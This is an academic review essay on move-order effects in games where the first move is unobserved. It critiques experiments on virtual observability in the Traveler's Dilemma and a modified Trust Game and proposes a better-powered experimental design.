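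Abele, Bless and Ehrhart (2004) propose another explanation in *Social information processing in strategic decision-making*. They suggest that simultaneous choice reminds people of a game of chance, which makes a total loss more prominent, while moving in turn reminds them of dealing with another person, which makes them more trusting. Four experiments with a coordination game supported this. In one, they prompted some subjects to think about social interaction, and in another they asked subjects what they would do in a social interaction or a game of chance. In a fifth experiment, they reversed the effect by placing the game in a competitive setting. The Virtual Observability Refinement cannot predict that reversal because it depends only on payoffs and the order of moves.

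First movers may also feel that their choice influences the other player, even though they know that it stays hidden. Capra and colleagues relate this to the illusion of causality, the mistaken belief that one event causes another. Such a player would cooperate in the U/D game above, expecting the other to respond in kind. A Matching Pennies experiment that Camerer describes fits poorly with the idea that first movers feel their choice is seen. Players who wanted the coins to differ could pick heads or tails or leave the choice to a chance device. If they felt that a later opponent would in effect see their pick, they should have used the device when they moved first, but they were more likely to use it when the opponent had already moved.

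Rapoport asked the players in the pool game to estimate the others' requests. Estimates for earlier players depended significantly on the player's own place in line, but estimates for later players did not. Rapoport takes this to mean that subjects think about what has already happened and not about how later players will respond, which would leave little room for an illusion of influence. But the actual average requests also varied less with position for later players (from 111 to 102 units) than for earlier players (from 139 to 120), which weakens this evidence.

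In a three-player game, Sadanand and Tsakas found some evidence that subjects acted as if the next player, but not the one after, might see their move. When the researchers reversed the order so that the third player moved first, this player sometimes aimed for a favourite equilibrium that would have paid the three players 3, 3 and 2. The other two often anticipated the move and exploited it, earning 4 each while the first mover got nothing.

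## Timing experiments in games with one equilibrium, and how to read a result of no change

The clearest effects of an unobserved move order come from games with several equilibria, such as the battle of the sexes. In games with a single equilibrium, the Virtual Observability Refinement predicts no effect, as standard theory does. General Virtual Observability predicts a change in some of these games, so those are the games to test it on.

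### Can moving first support an outcome that is no equilibrium?

Güth, Huck and Rapoport (1998), in *The limitations of the positional order effect*, asked whether going first can support "silent threats" and behaviour outside equilibrium. Sadanand and Tsakas describe the latter as a first mover steering play towards a non-equilibrium outcome that this player prefers. In the U/D game, for example, a Row player who moves first might choose U unseen, hoping that Column will guess this and play l, which would give both players 3 instead of 1. In the L/R game, a Column player who moves first might make a silent threat by choosing l unseen, hoping that Row will expect it and play safe with L.

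According to Capra and colleagues, Güth and colleagues found that the order of moves had no effect in dominance-solvable games. Capra and colleagues later describe these as matrix games with a single equilibrium in which "dominance was weak". That could mean ties or small margins. They write "weakly dominated" elsewhere, which suggests ties, but the sentence after the remark mentions "weak strategic incentives", which suggests small margins. They give neither the payoffs nor the number of subjects, so their summary does not settle the question.

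On either reading, a first mover would have lost little by trying for a better outcome, so an order effect should have been easier to find than in a game with large margins. Capra and colleagues suggest the opposite, that weak incentives make players pay less attention to who goes first.

Other authors cite the same experiments for a positive result. Hammond lists them among studies in which the first mover did better in the battle of the sexes, and Poulsen and Roos's *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009) cites them as evidence that the order of moves can influence behaviour. Both descriptions can be right if order mattered in some of the games and not in others, as the word "limitations" in the original paper's title implies.

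Hammond also criticises one treatment, in which the first mover could send the second a message. The instructions stated that "B learns about A's decision", which may have kept subjects from realising that a message could be false. Anyone building on the null result should first check which games produced it and how many subjects played them.

### Hiding a treasure and hiding a secret

Penczynski (2015), in *Strategic Thinking*, varied the order of moves only through the story, while players chose at the same time in every version. In one version, a hider put a treasure in one of four places labelled A, B, A and A, and a seeker looked in one of them, so the story had the hider moving first. In another, the hider had a secret to discuss in one of four rooms, and the seeker chose one room to wiretap. Here the seeker moved first in the story, because a wiretap has to be planted before the conversation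 starts. In a third version, the hider placed a mine and won if the seeker found it.

Hide-and-seek has no dominated strategy, and in its only equilibrium both players choose each place a quarter of the time. The Virtual Observability Refinement therefore predicts that timing has no effect. General Virtual Observability does not predict where people will hide, because a first mover who expects to be seen expects to lose whichever place they choose.

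Subjects played in teams of two. Each member sent the other a suggested choice and a written argument for it, and the computer then picked one member's final decision at random, so both had a reason to argue convincingly. Two research assistants used the arguments to judge how many steps of reasoning each subject took. There were 114 subjects in the treasure version, 110 in the mine version and 112 in the secret version, but some wrote nothing that the assistants could classify. The table shows the estimated shares of level-1 and level-2 players and the average level.

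| Version | Role in the story | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | Hider, first | 48% | 20% | 1.22 |
| Treasure | Seeker, second | 27% | 34% | 1.25 |
| Secret | Seeker, first | 29% | 21% | 1.93 |
| Secret | Hider, second | 23% | 30% | 1.91 |
| Mine | Hider, first | 42% | 26% | 1.54 |
| Mine | Seeker, second | 38% | 18% | 1.45 |

In the treasure and secret versions, first movers were more often level 1 and second movers more often level 2. Penczynski suggests that people find it easiest to begin with the player who moves last. A level-1 treasure hider thinks about a naive seeker, and a level-2 seeker thinks about a hider who thinks about a naive seeker, so both start from the seeker. Solving a game backwards also starts from the last move, which may be why people sometimes act as if they had seen a hidden move.

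The evidence for this is uneven. The difference in level-1 players is clear in the treasure version but much less clear in the secret version, and in the mine version level 1 was also the most common level among second movers. Outcomes hardly changed. Seekers would have found the treasure 25.4 per cent of the time and the secret 26.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in equilibrium.

The estimates from this experiment do not support the conclusion Capra and colleagues cite it for, that first movers reason more deeply when the game is sequential. Within each version, the two roles have almost the same average level of reasoning. Every version's story also included an order of moves, so there is no version without one to compare. Both roles have a higher average in the secret version than in the treasure version, but Penczynski ran the secret version in Mannheim and the treasure version in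 London, so the difference may come from the location.

### Acting as if the other player will see

General Virtual Observability turns the idea of a move that feels observed into exact predictions. For two players, Capra and colleagues define it by four conditions:

1. The first mover assumes that the second will see the move and make a best reply to it.
2. The first mover chooses whatever does best against those replies.
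3. The second mover, who sees nothing, correctly predicts the first mover's choice.
4. The second mover makes a best reply to that prediction.

The players' only mistake is the assumption in the first condition. The definition adapts an equilibrium concept that Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey built around the illusion of causality. In a related model by Daley and Sadowski, players expect others to copy their hidden choice. In this definition, they expect others to make a best reply to it, so the two expectations differ whenever copying isn't a best reply.

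The Traveler's Dilemma is such a game. Capra and colleagues let subjects claim between $4 and $8 in steps of 50 cents, with a reward and penalty of $1. A second traveller who saw a claim above $4 would undercut it by 50 cents. The first traveller would then receive the lower claim minus the penalty, which is $1.50 less than their own claim.

| First traveller's claim | Reply if seen | First traveller's payoff |
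|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| $4.50 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| $5.00 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| $6.00 | $5.50 | $4.50 |
| $7.00 | $6.50 | $5.50 |
| $8.00 | $7.50 | $6.50 |

The penalty looks unavoidable for any claim above $4, so the first traveller might as well make a high claim, and chooses $8. The second traveller expects this and claims $7.50. In the simultaneous version nobody moves first, so General Virtual Observability predicts the Nash equilibrium, in which both claim $4. It therefore predicts that both players claim more when one moves first, and that the first mover claims the most.

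### First movers went the other way

Between September and November 2025, 108 people at the Claremont Colleges in California each played four games once, two of them versions of the Traveler's Dilemma. In the simultaneous version, the travellers chose at the same time. In the sequential version, the second traveller waited until the first had confirmed a claim but did not see it. Subjects alternated between these and the other two games, learned no results until the end, and earned $20.86 on average. Eight of the 16 sessions, with 58 subjects, started with the sequential version, and the other eight started with the simultaneous one.

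| | Subjects | Average claim | Claimed $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 108 | $5.94 | 26% |
| First movers | 54 | $5.57 | 37% |
| Second movers | 54 | $6.14 | 15% |

First movers claimed less than second movers (p = 0.039), the opposite of what General Virtual Observability predicted, and chose the equilibrium claim of $4 more than twice as often (p = 0.009). Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people examine the game more carefully. If so, this did not increase equilibrium play overall. Judging by the percentages, 20 first movers and 8 second movers claimed $4, and the total of 28 is the same as in the simultaneous version. Going second seems to have reduced equilibrium play about as much as going first increased it.

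The 57-cent gap between the two roles overstates the effect of order. Everyone also played the simultaneous version, so Capra and colleagues could compare each subject's claims in the two versions. First movers claimed 27 cents less when they went first than in the simultaneous version, and second movers claimed 9 cents more when they went second. In the simultaneous version, therefore, the people who served as first movers claimed about $5.84 and the others about $6.05, so 21 cents of the gap existed without any order of moves. Chance could have put more cautious people in the first role, or subjects who started with the sequential version may have carried a habit over into the simultaneous one. Either way, about 36 cents of the gap remain to be explained by the order.

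The tests that compare subjects with themselves are also weaker than the ones that compare the two roles. The fall of 27 cents among first movers has a p-value of 0.041 in a one-tailed test, which counts only a fall as evidence. A two-tailed test would double this to about 0.08. A one-tailed test needs a reason, stated in advance, to expect a change in one direction, but one of the paper's two hypotheses predicted no change and the other predicted a rise. Compared with the simultaneous version, first movers chose $4 more often (p = 0.083) and second movers less often (p = 0.058), but both differences are significant only at the 10 per cent level. With seven tests on the same game, a strict correction would require p-values below 0.007, and none of them is that low.

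Somewhat reassuringly, the gap between first and second movers was almost the same in the sessions that began with the sequential version (57 cents) as in the others (56 cents). The gap may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

A milder version of the same mistake could explain why some people claimed less. Sadanand and Tsakas model players who believe that the next player will see their move with some probability. Suppose a first traveller expects a 48 per cent chance that the other will claim $4 and a 52 per cent chance of $5.50. Claiming $5 then pays $4.56 on average, against $4.52 for $4 and $3.78 for $8. If the traveller also sees a 10 per cent chance of being seen and undercut, the averages for $5, $4 and $8 become $4.45, $4.47 and $4.05, so $4 is the best claim. Above a chance of about 23 per cent, $8 is the best. A slight belief in being observed can therefore lower a claim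 to the equilibrium, while a strong one can raise it to the top of the range. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data, and it requires a traveller who was almost indifferent between $4 and $5 to begin with.

### A trust game that dominance solves

The other two games were versions of a modified Trust Game. An investor and a trustee each start with $4. The investor sends between $0 and $4, and the experimenter triples it. Without seeing the amount, the trustee chooses to return $0, $2, $4, $6 or $8. If the return is at least twice the amount sent, the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise each player gets only $2. In one version the investor chose first, and in the other the trustee did. The table lists the investor's payoff first.

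| Investor sends | Returns $0 | Returns $2 | Returns $4 | Returns $6 | Returns $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$0** | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 8, 0 | 10, −2 | 12, −4 |
| **$1** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 9, 1 | 11, −1 |
| **$2** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 10, 2 |
| **$3** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 7, 7 | 9, 5 |
| **$4** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 8, 8 |

Two rounds of strict dominance solve this game, although Capra and colleagues write that it "is not dominance-solvable", in contrast to the Traveler's Dilemma. Under their payoff formulas, sending $0 strictly dominates every other choice for the investor, because it pays at least $1 more whatever the trustee does. Once the investor sends nothing, the trustee loses a dollar for each dollar returned, so the trustee returns nothing and each player gets $4.

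General Virtual Observability predicts that the order of moves matters here. An investor who goes first and expects to be seen thinks the trustee will return exactly twice the amount sent, since this is the cheapest way to avoid the $2 outcome. That would leave the investor with $4 plus the amount sent, so they send everything, and the trustee returns $8. A trustee who goes first expects the investor to send nothing whatever the return, and so returns nothing. Under the refinement, the order makes no difference, because full investment is not an equilibrium. An investor who was sure of getting $8 back would earn $12 by sending nothing.

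| | Investor first | Trustee first | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | $1.94 | $1.98 | −$0.04 | 0.795 |
| Average amount returned | $5.52 | $5.37 | +$0.15 | 0.660 |

If all subjects had followed General Virtual Observability, the amount sent would have differed by $4 and the amount returned by $8. The data rule this out. They also rule out the dominance solution as a description of behaviour, since investors sent $1.94 on average, which means that at least 48 per cent of them sent something.

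### What could explain no change

The lack of a second equilibrium to select could explain the Trust Game result. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the first movers in the Traveler's Dilemma are evidence that the order of moves sometimes matters even in a game with a single equilibrium. Students in Rapoport's pool experiment also asked for less the later their turn came, although the game had only one equilibrium with positive expected payoffs.

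A second equilibrium does not guarantee an effect either. Poulsen and Roos had pairs of students in Copenhagen divide 100 points by stating demands, and both got nothing if the demands exceeded 100. Player B could choose whether to see A's demand first. B made this choice before A stated a demand in one treatment and afterwards in another, but A never learned what B had chosen. Poulsen (2007) points out in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier version of the study, that looking at A's demand and making the best reply weakly dominates B's other strategies. But there is also an equilibrium in which B refuses to look and both demand 50. If B felt as though A could see the choice, refusing to look would be attractive, because A could no longer count on B accepting whatever was left.

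Over 15 rounds with changing partners, B players whose choice A could not see refused to look 18 per cent of the time when they chose before A and 11 per cent when they chose after. The difference was in the direction that virtual observability predicts, but it was weak in the early rounds and insignificant later. When A could see B's choice, B players refused 71 per cent of the time on average, and more than 85 per cent towards the end. So subjects understood why they should refuse when A could see their choice, but mostly didn't act as if A could see it when A could not. The comparison between the two unobserved treatments rests on 22 and 32 B players.

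The order of moves works by changing what a player expects from the other, so it may have no effect if expectations stay the same or barely affect choices. A level-1 player assumes random play whoever goes first. An investor who cares only about money sends nothing whatever the trustee does. The trustee's best choice does depend on beliefs, but they make little difference to the payoff. A trustee who thinks all five amounts equally likely expects $2.40 from returning nothing, $2.60 from returning $2 or $4, $2.40 from $6 and $2.00 from $8. Even if the order shifted these beliefs slightly, the best return would earn only a few cents more. Unlike Rapoport in the pool game, Capra and colleagues did not ask subjects what they expected, so we cannot tell from their data whether the order changed those expectations.

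Weak incentives explain the pattern badly, because the order of moves seems to have mattered in the game with small margins but not in the game with large ones. In the Trust Game, the smallest loss from sending money is $1. In the Traveler's Dilemma, claiming $7.50 instead of $8 makes a difference only if the other traveller claims one of those two amounts, and both claims earn the same against the other seven. The mixture of lower claims with the largest guaranteed advantage over $8 is sure to beat it by only about 7 cents.

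The comparison is also evidence against ties as a general explanation for finding no order effect. Order had no detectable effect in the Trust Game, where a single strategy strictly dominates all the others, but it did have an effect in the Traveler's Dilemma, where single strategies dominate only weakly until the last round of elimination.

If anything, ties may give beliefs about the order of moves more room to affect play. In the market-entry game of *Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007), incumbents had the market to themselves 45 per cent of the time and entrants 15 per cent, although repeated weak dominance favours the entrant. Even when neither firm had invested in advance, and both faced the same payoffs and decided at the same time, the incumbent took the market four times as often (48 against 12 per cent). Subjects seldom chose strategies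 that the first round of elimination removes. But 49 per cent of the incumbents' choices were strategies that the second round removes, because few entrants played in a way that made those strategies costly. The belief that the first mover should win could therefore persist through 25 rounds of play. Because players saw some of each other's moves, the experiment shows how such a belief can affect play but does not measure the effect of an unobserved order.

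Capra and colleagues favour fairness as the explanation for the null result in the Trust Game, as Weber and colleagues did for the ultimatum game, where proposers' offers were nearly the same in every order. Fairness does affect what people send, but in the Trust Game it points to the same outcome as General Virtual Observability when the investor goes first. If the return is exactly twice the amount sent, both players earn the same, and they earn most when the investor sends everything. A fair-minded investor who felt observed would therefore have had two reasons to send $4, and the average sent was only $1.94, so it could have risen considerably.

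Fairness could still hide an effect of move order if people follow a fixed rule, such as sending half of what they have. Investors in the original version of the game typically do send about half, and those in Claremont did too. Such a rule would make their choices insensitive to order and to much else. An experimenter could test for it by letting a program decide for the trustee, with no one receiving the program's earnings, and checking whether investors still send half.

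### What the null result can rule out

The remaining explanation is that order had an effect and the experiment was too small to find it. For two groups of n people each, with standard deviation s, a test at the 5 per cent level will detect a true difference 80 per cent of the time if the difference is about

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent test, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each order of the Trust Game had 54 investors, and the standard deviations of the amounts sent were 1.38 and 1.22, or about 1.3. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was therefore about $0.70, on a scale from $0 to $4. For the amounts returned, it was about $1.17, on a scale from $0 to $8. Subjects played once and learned nothing between games, so each one counts as a separate observation, which is an advantage over experiments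 with repeated play.

A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value of 0.795. The difference in the amount sent was −$0.04, with a 95 per cent interval from about −$0.53 to $0.45. If some investors send $4 instead of $2 because they feel observed when they go first, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 23 per cent of investors doing so. The result rules out General Virtual Observability as a description of everyone, but it is compatible with one investor in five behaving that way.

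Comparing each subject's choices in the two orders did not help much. Roles were random in each game, so only 60 of the 108 subjects had the same role in both orders. The average change in the amount sent was −$0.03 (p = 0.901). If half of the 60 were investors, the p-value implies that the change had a standard deviation of about $1.45 across subjects, and the smallest reliably detectable change was again about $0.75. Keeping everyone in the same role would have nearly doubled the number of usable pairs with the same 108 subjects.

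Sample size also matters for the positive result. With standard deviations of about $1.50, a true gap of 57 cents between first and second movers would have been significant at the 5 per cent level only about half the time. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because only the larger estimates reach significance. Replicating the 27-cent fall among first movers, using a two-tailed test that compares each subject with themselves, would require about 135 first movers, two and a half times as many as in Claremont.

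Concluding that order matters in one game but not in the other also requires a test of the difference between the two effects, even though one p-value is below 0.05 and the other far above it. The effects are 57 and 4 cents, on ranges that are both $4 wide. The difference of 53 cents has a standard error of about 39 cents, so it is well within what chance would produce. These data therefore cannot establish that order affects behavior differently in the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game, let alone that fairness or dominance is the reason.

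### A design that could separate the explanations

The Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game differ in their margins, ties, rounds of dominance and scope for generosity all at once. A better experiment would change one payoff in a single small table. The U/D game would work for this if Row's payoff at (D, l) changes from 4 to x.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3,3 | 0,0 |
| **D** | x,0 | 1,1 |

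With x = 4, D strictly dominates U by 1 in both columns. With x = 3.1, D still strictly dominates U, but by only 0.1 against l. With x = 3, the two strategies tie against l, and (U, l) becomes a second equilibrium. Column's payoffs are the same in all three games. The experiment would compare how often Row players choose U when both players choose at once with how often they choose it when Row moves first without Column seeing the choice.

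| x | Dominance of D | Equilibria without randomising | Refinement predicts | General version predicts | If going first sharpens reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Strict, smallest margin 1 | (D, r) | No change | More U | Less U |
| 3.1 | Strict, smallest margin 0.1 | (D, r) | No change | More U | Less U |
| 3 | Weak, with a tie | (D, r) and (U, l) | More U | More U | Less U |

The Virtual Observability Refinement predicts a jump between 3.1 and 3, because the second equilibrium appears there. General Virtual Observability predicts the same rise in U for all three values, and Capra and colleagues' careful-reasoning account predicts a fall.

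The size of the effect is informative as well. Let π be the probability that Row puts on being seen and q the probability that an unseeing Column plays l. If Row is seen, U pays 2 more than D. If not, D pays more by x − 3 against l and by 1 against r. Row should choose U if

2π > (1 − π)[(x − 3)q + (1 − q)]

When x = 4, this holds only if π is above one-third, regardless of what Row expects Column to do. If q is 0.9, the threshold falls to 9 per cent for x = 3.1 and 5 per cent for x = 3. A partial feeling of being observed should therefore matter more as the margin shrinks. If weak incentives instead make people ignore the order of moves, as Capra and colleagues suggest in discussing Güth and colleagues, the effect should shrink with the margin. Muller and Sadanand test virtual observability against iterated dominance in a three-strategy game, but varying a single payoff makes it easier to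 tell which feature of the game is responsible for the result.

(U, l) is the better outcome for both players, so a generous Row player has a reason to choose U in every version. Comparing the two orders within each table largely removes the effect of generosity. All versions should use the same table and minimum reading time, and each Row player should play only one version, so that choices don't carry over between versions. After choosing, Row players should estimate how many of ten Column players will choose l. If the order changes choices but not these estimates, a feeling of influence is a better explanation than a change in beliefs.

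The same experiment should include a battle of the sexes for a separate group from the same pool of subjects. Cooper and colleagues found that subjects in this game chose their favourite strategy more often when they moved first, even though the other player could not see the move. If the new subjects do not do the same, they may have missed the instruction about order, and no change in the U/D game would then be little evidence about dominance.

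The experimenter should also decide beforehand what size of effect is worth detecting. Detecting a rise in U from 25 to 40 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 150 Row players in each order, or 900 across both orders of the three tables. The experimenter need not recruit as many Column players, since one Column player's choice can set the payoffs of several Row players. With 150 Row players in each order, a null result would have a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 points on either side of the estimate, narrow enough to exclude an effect like the 26-point rise that Cooper and colleagues found.
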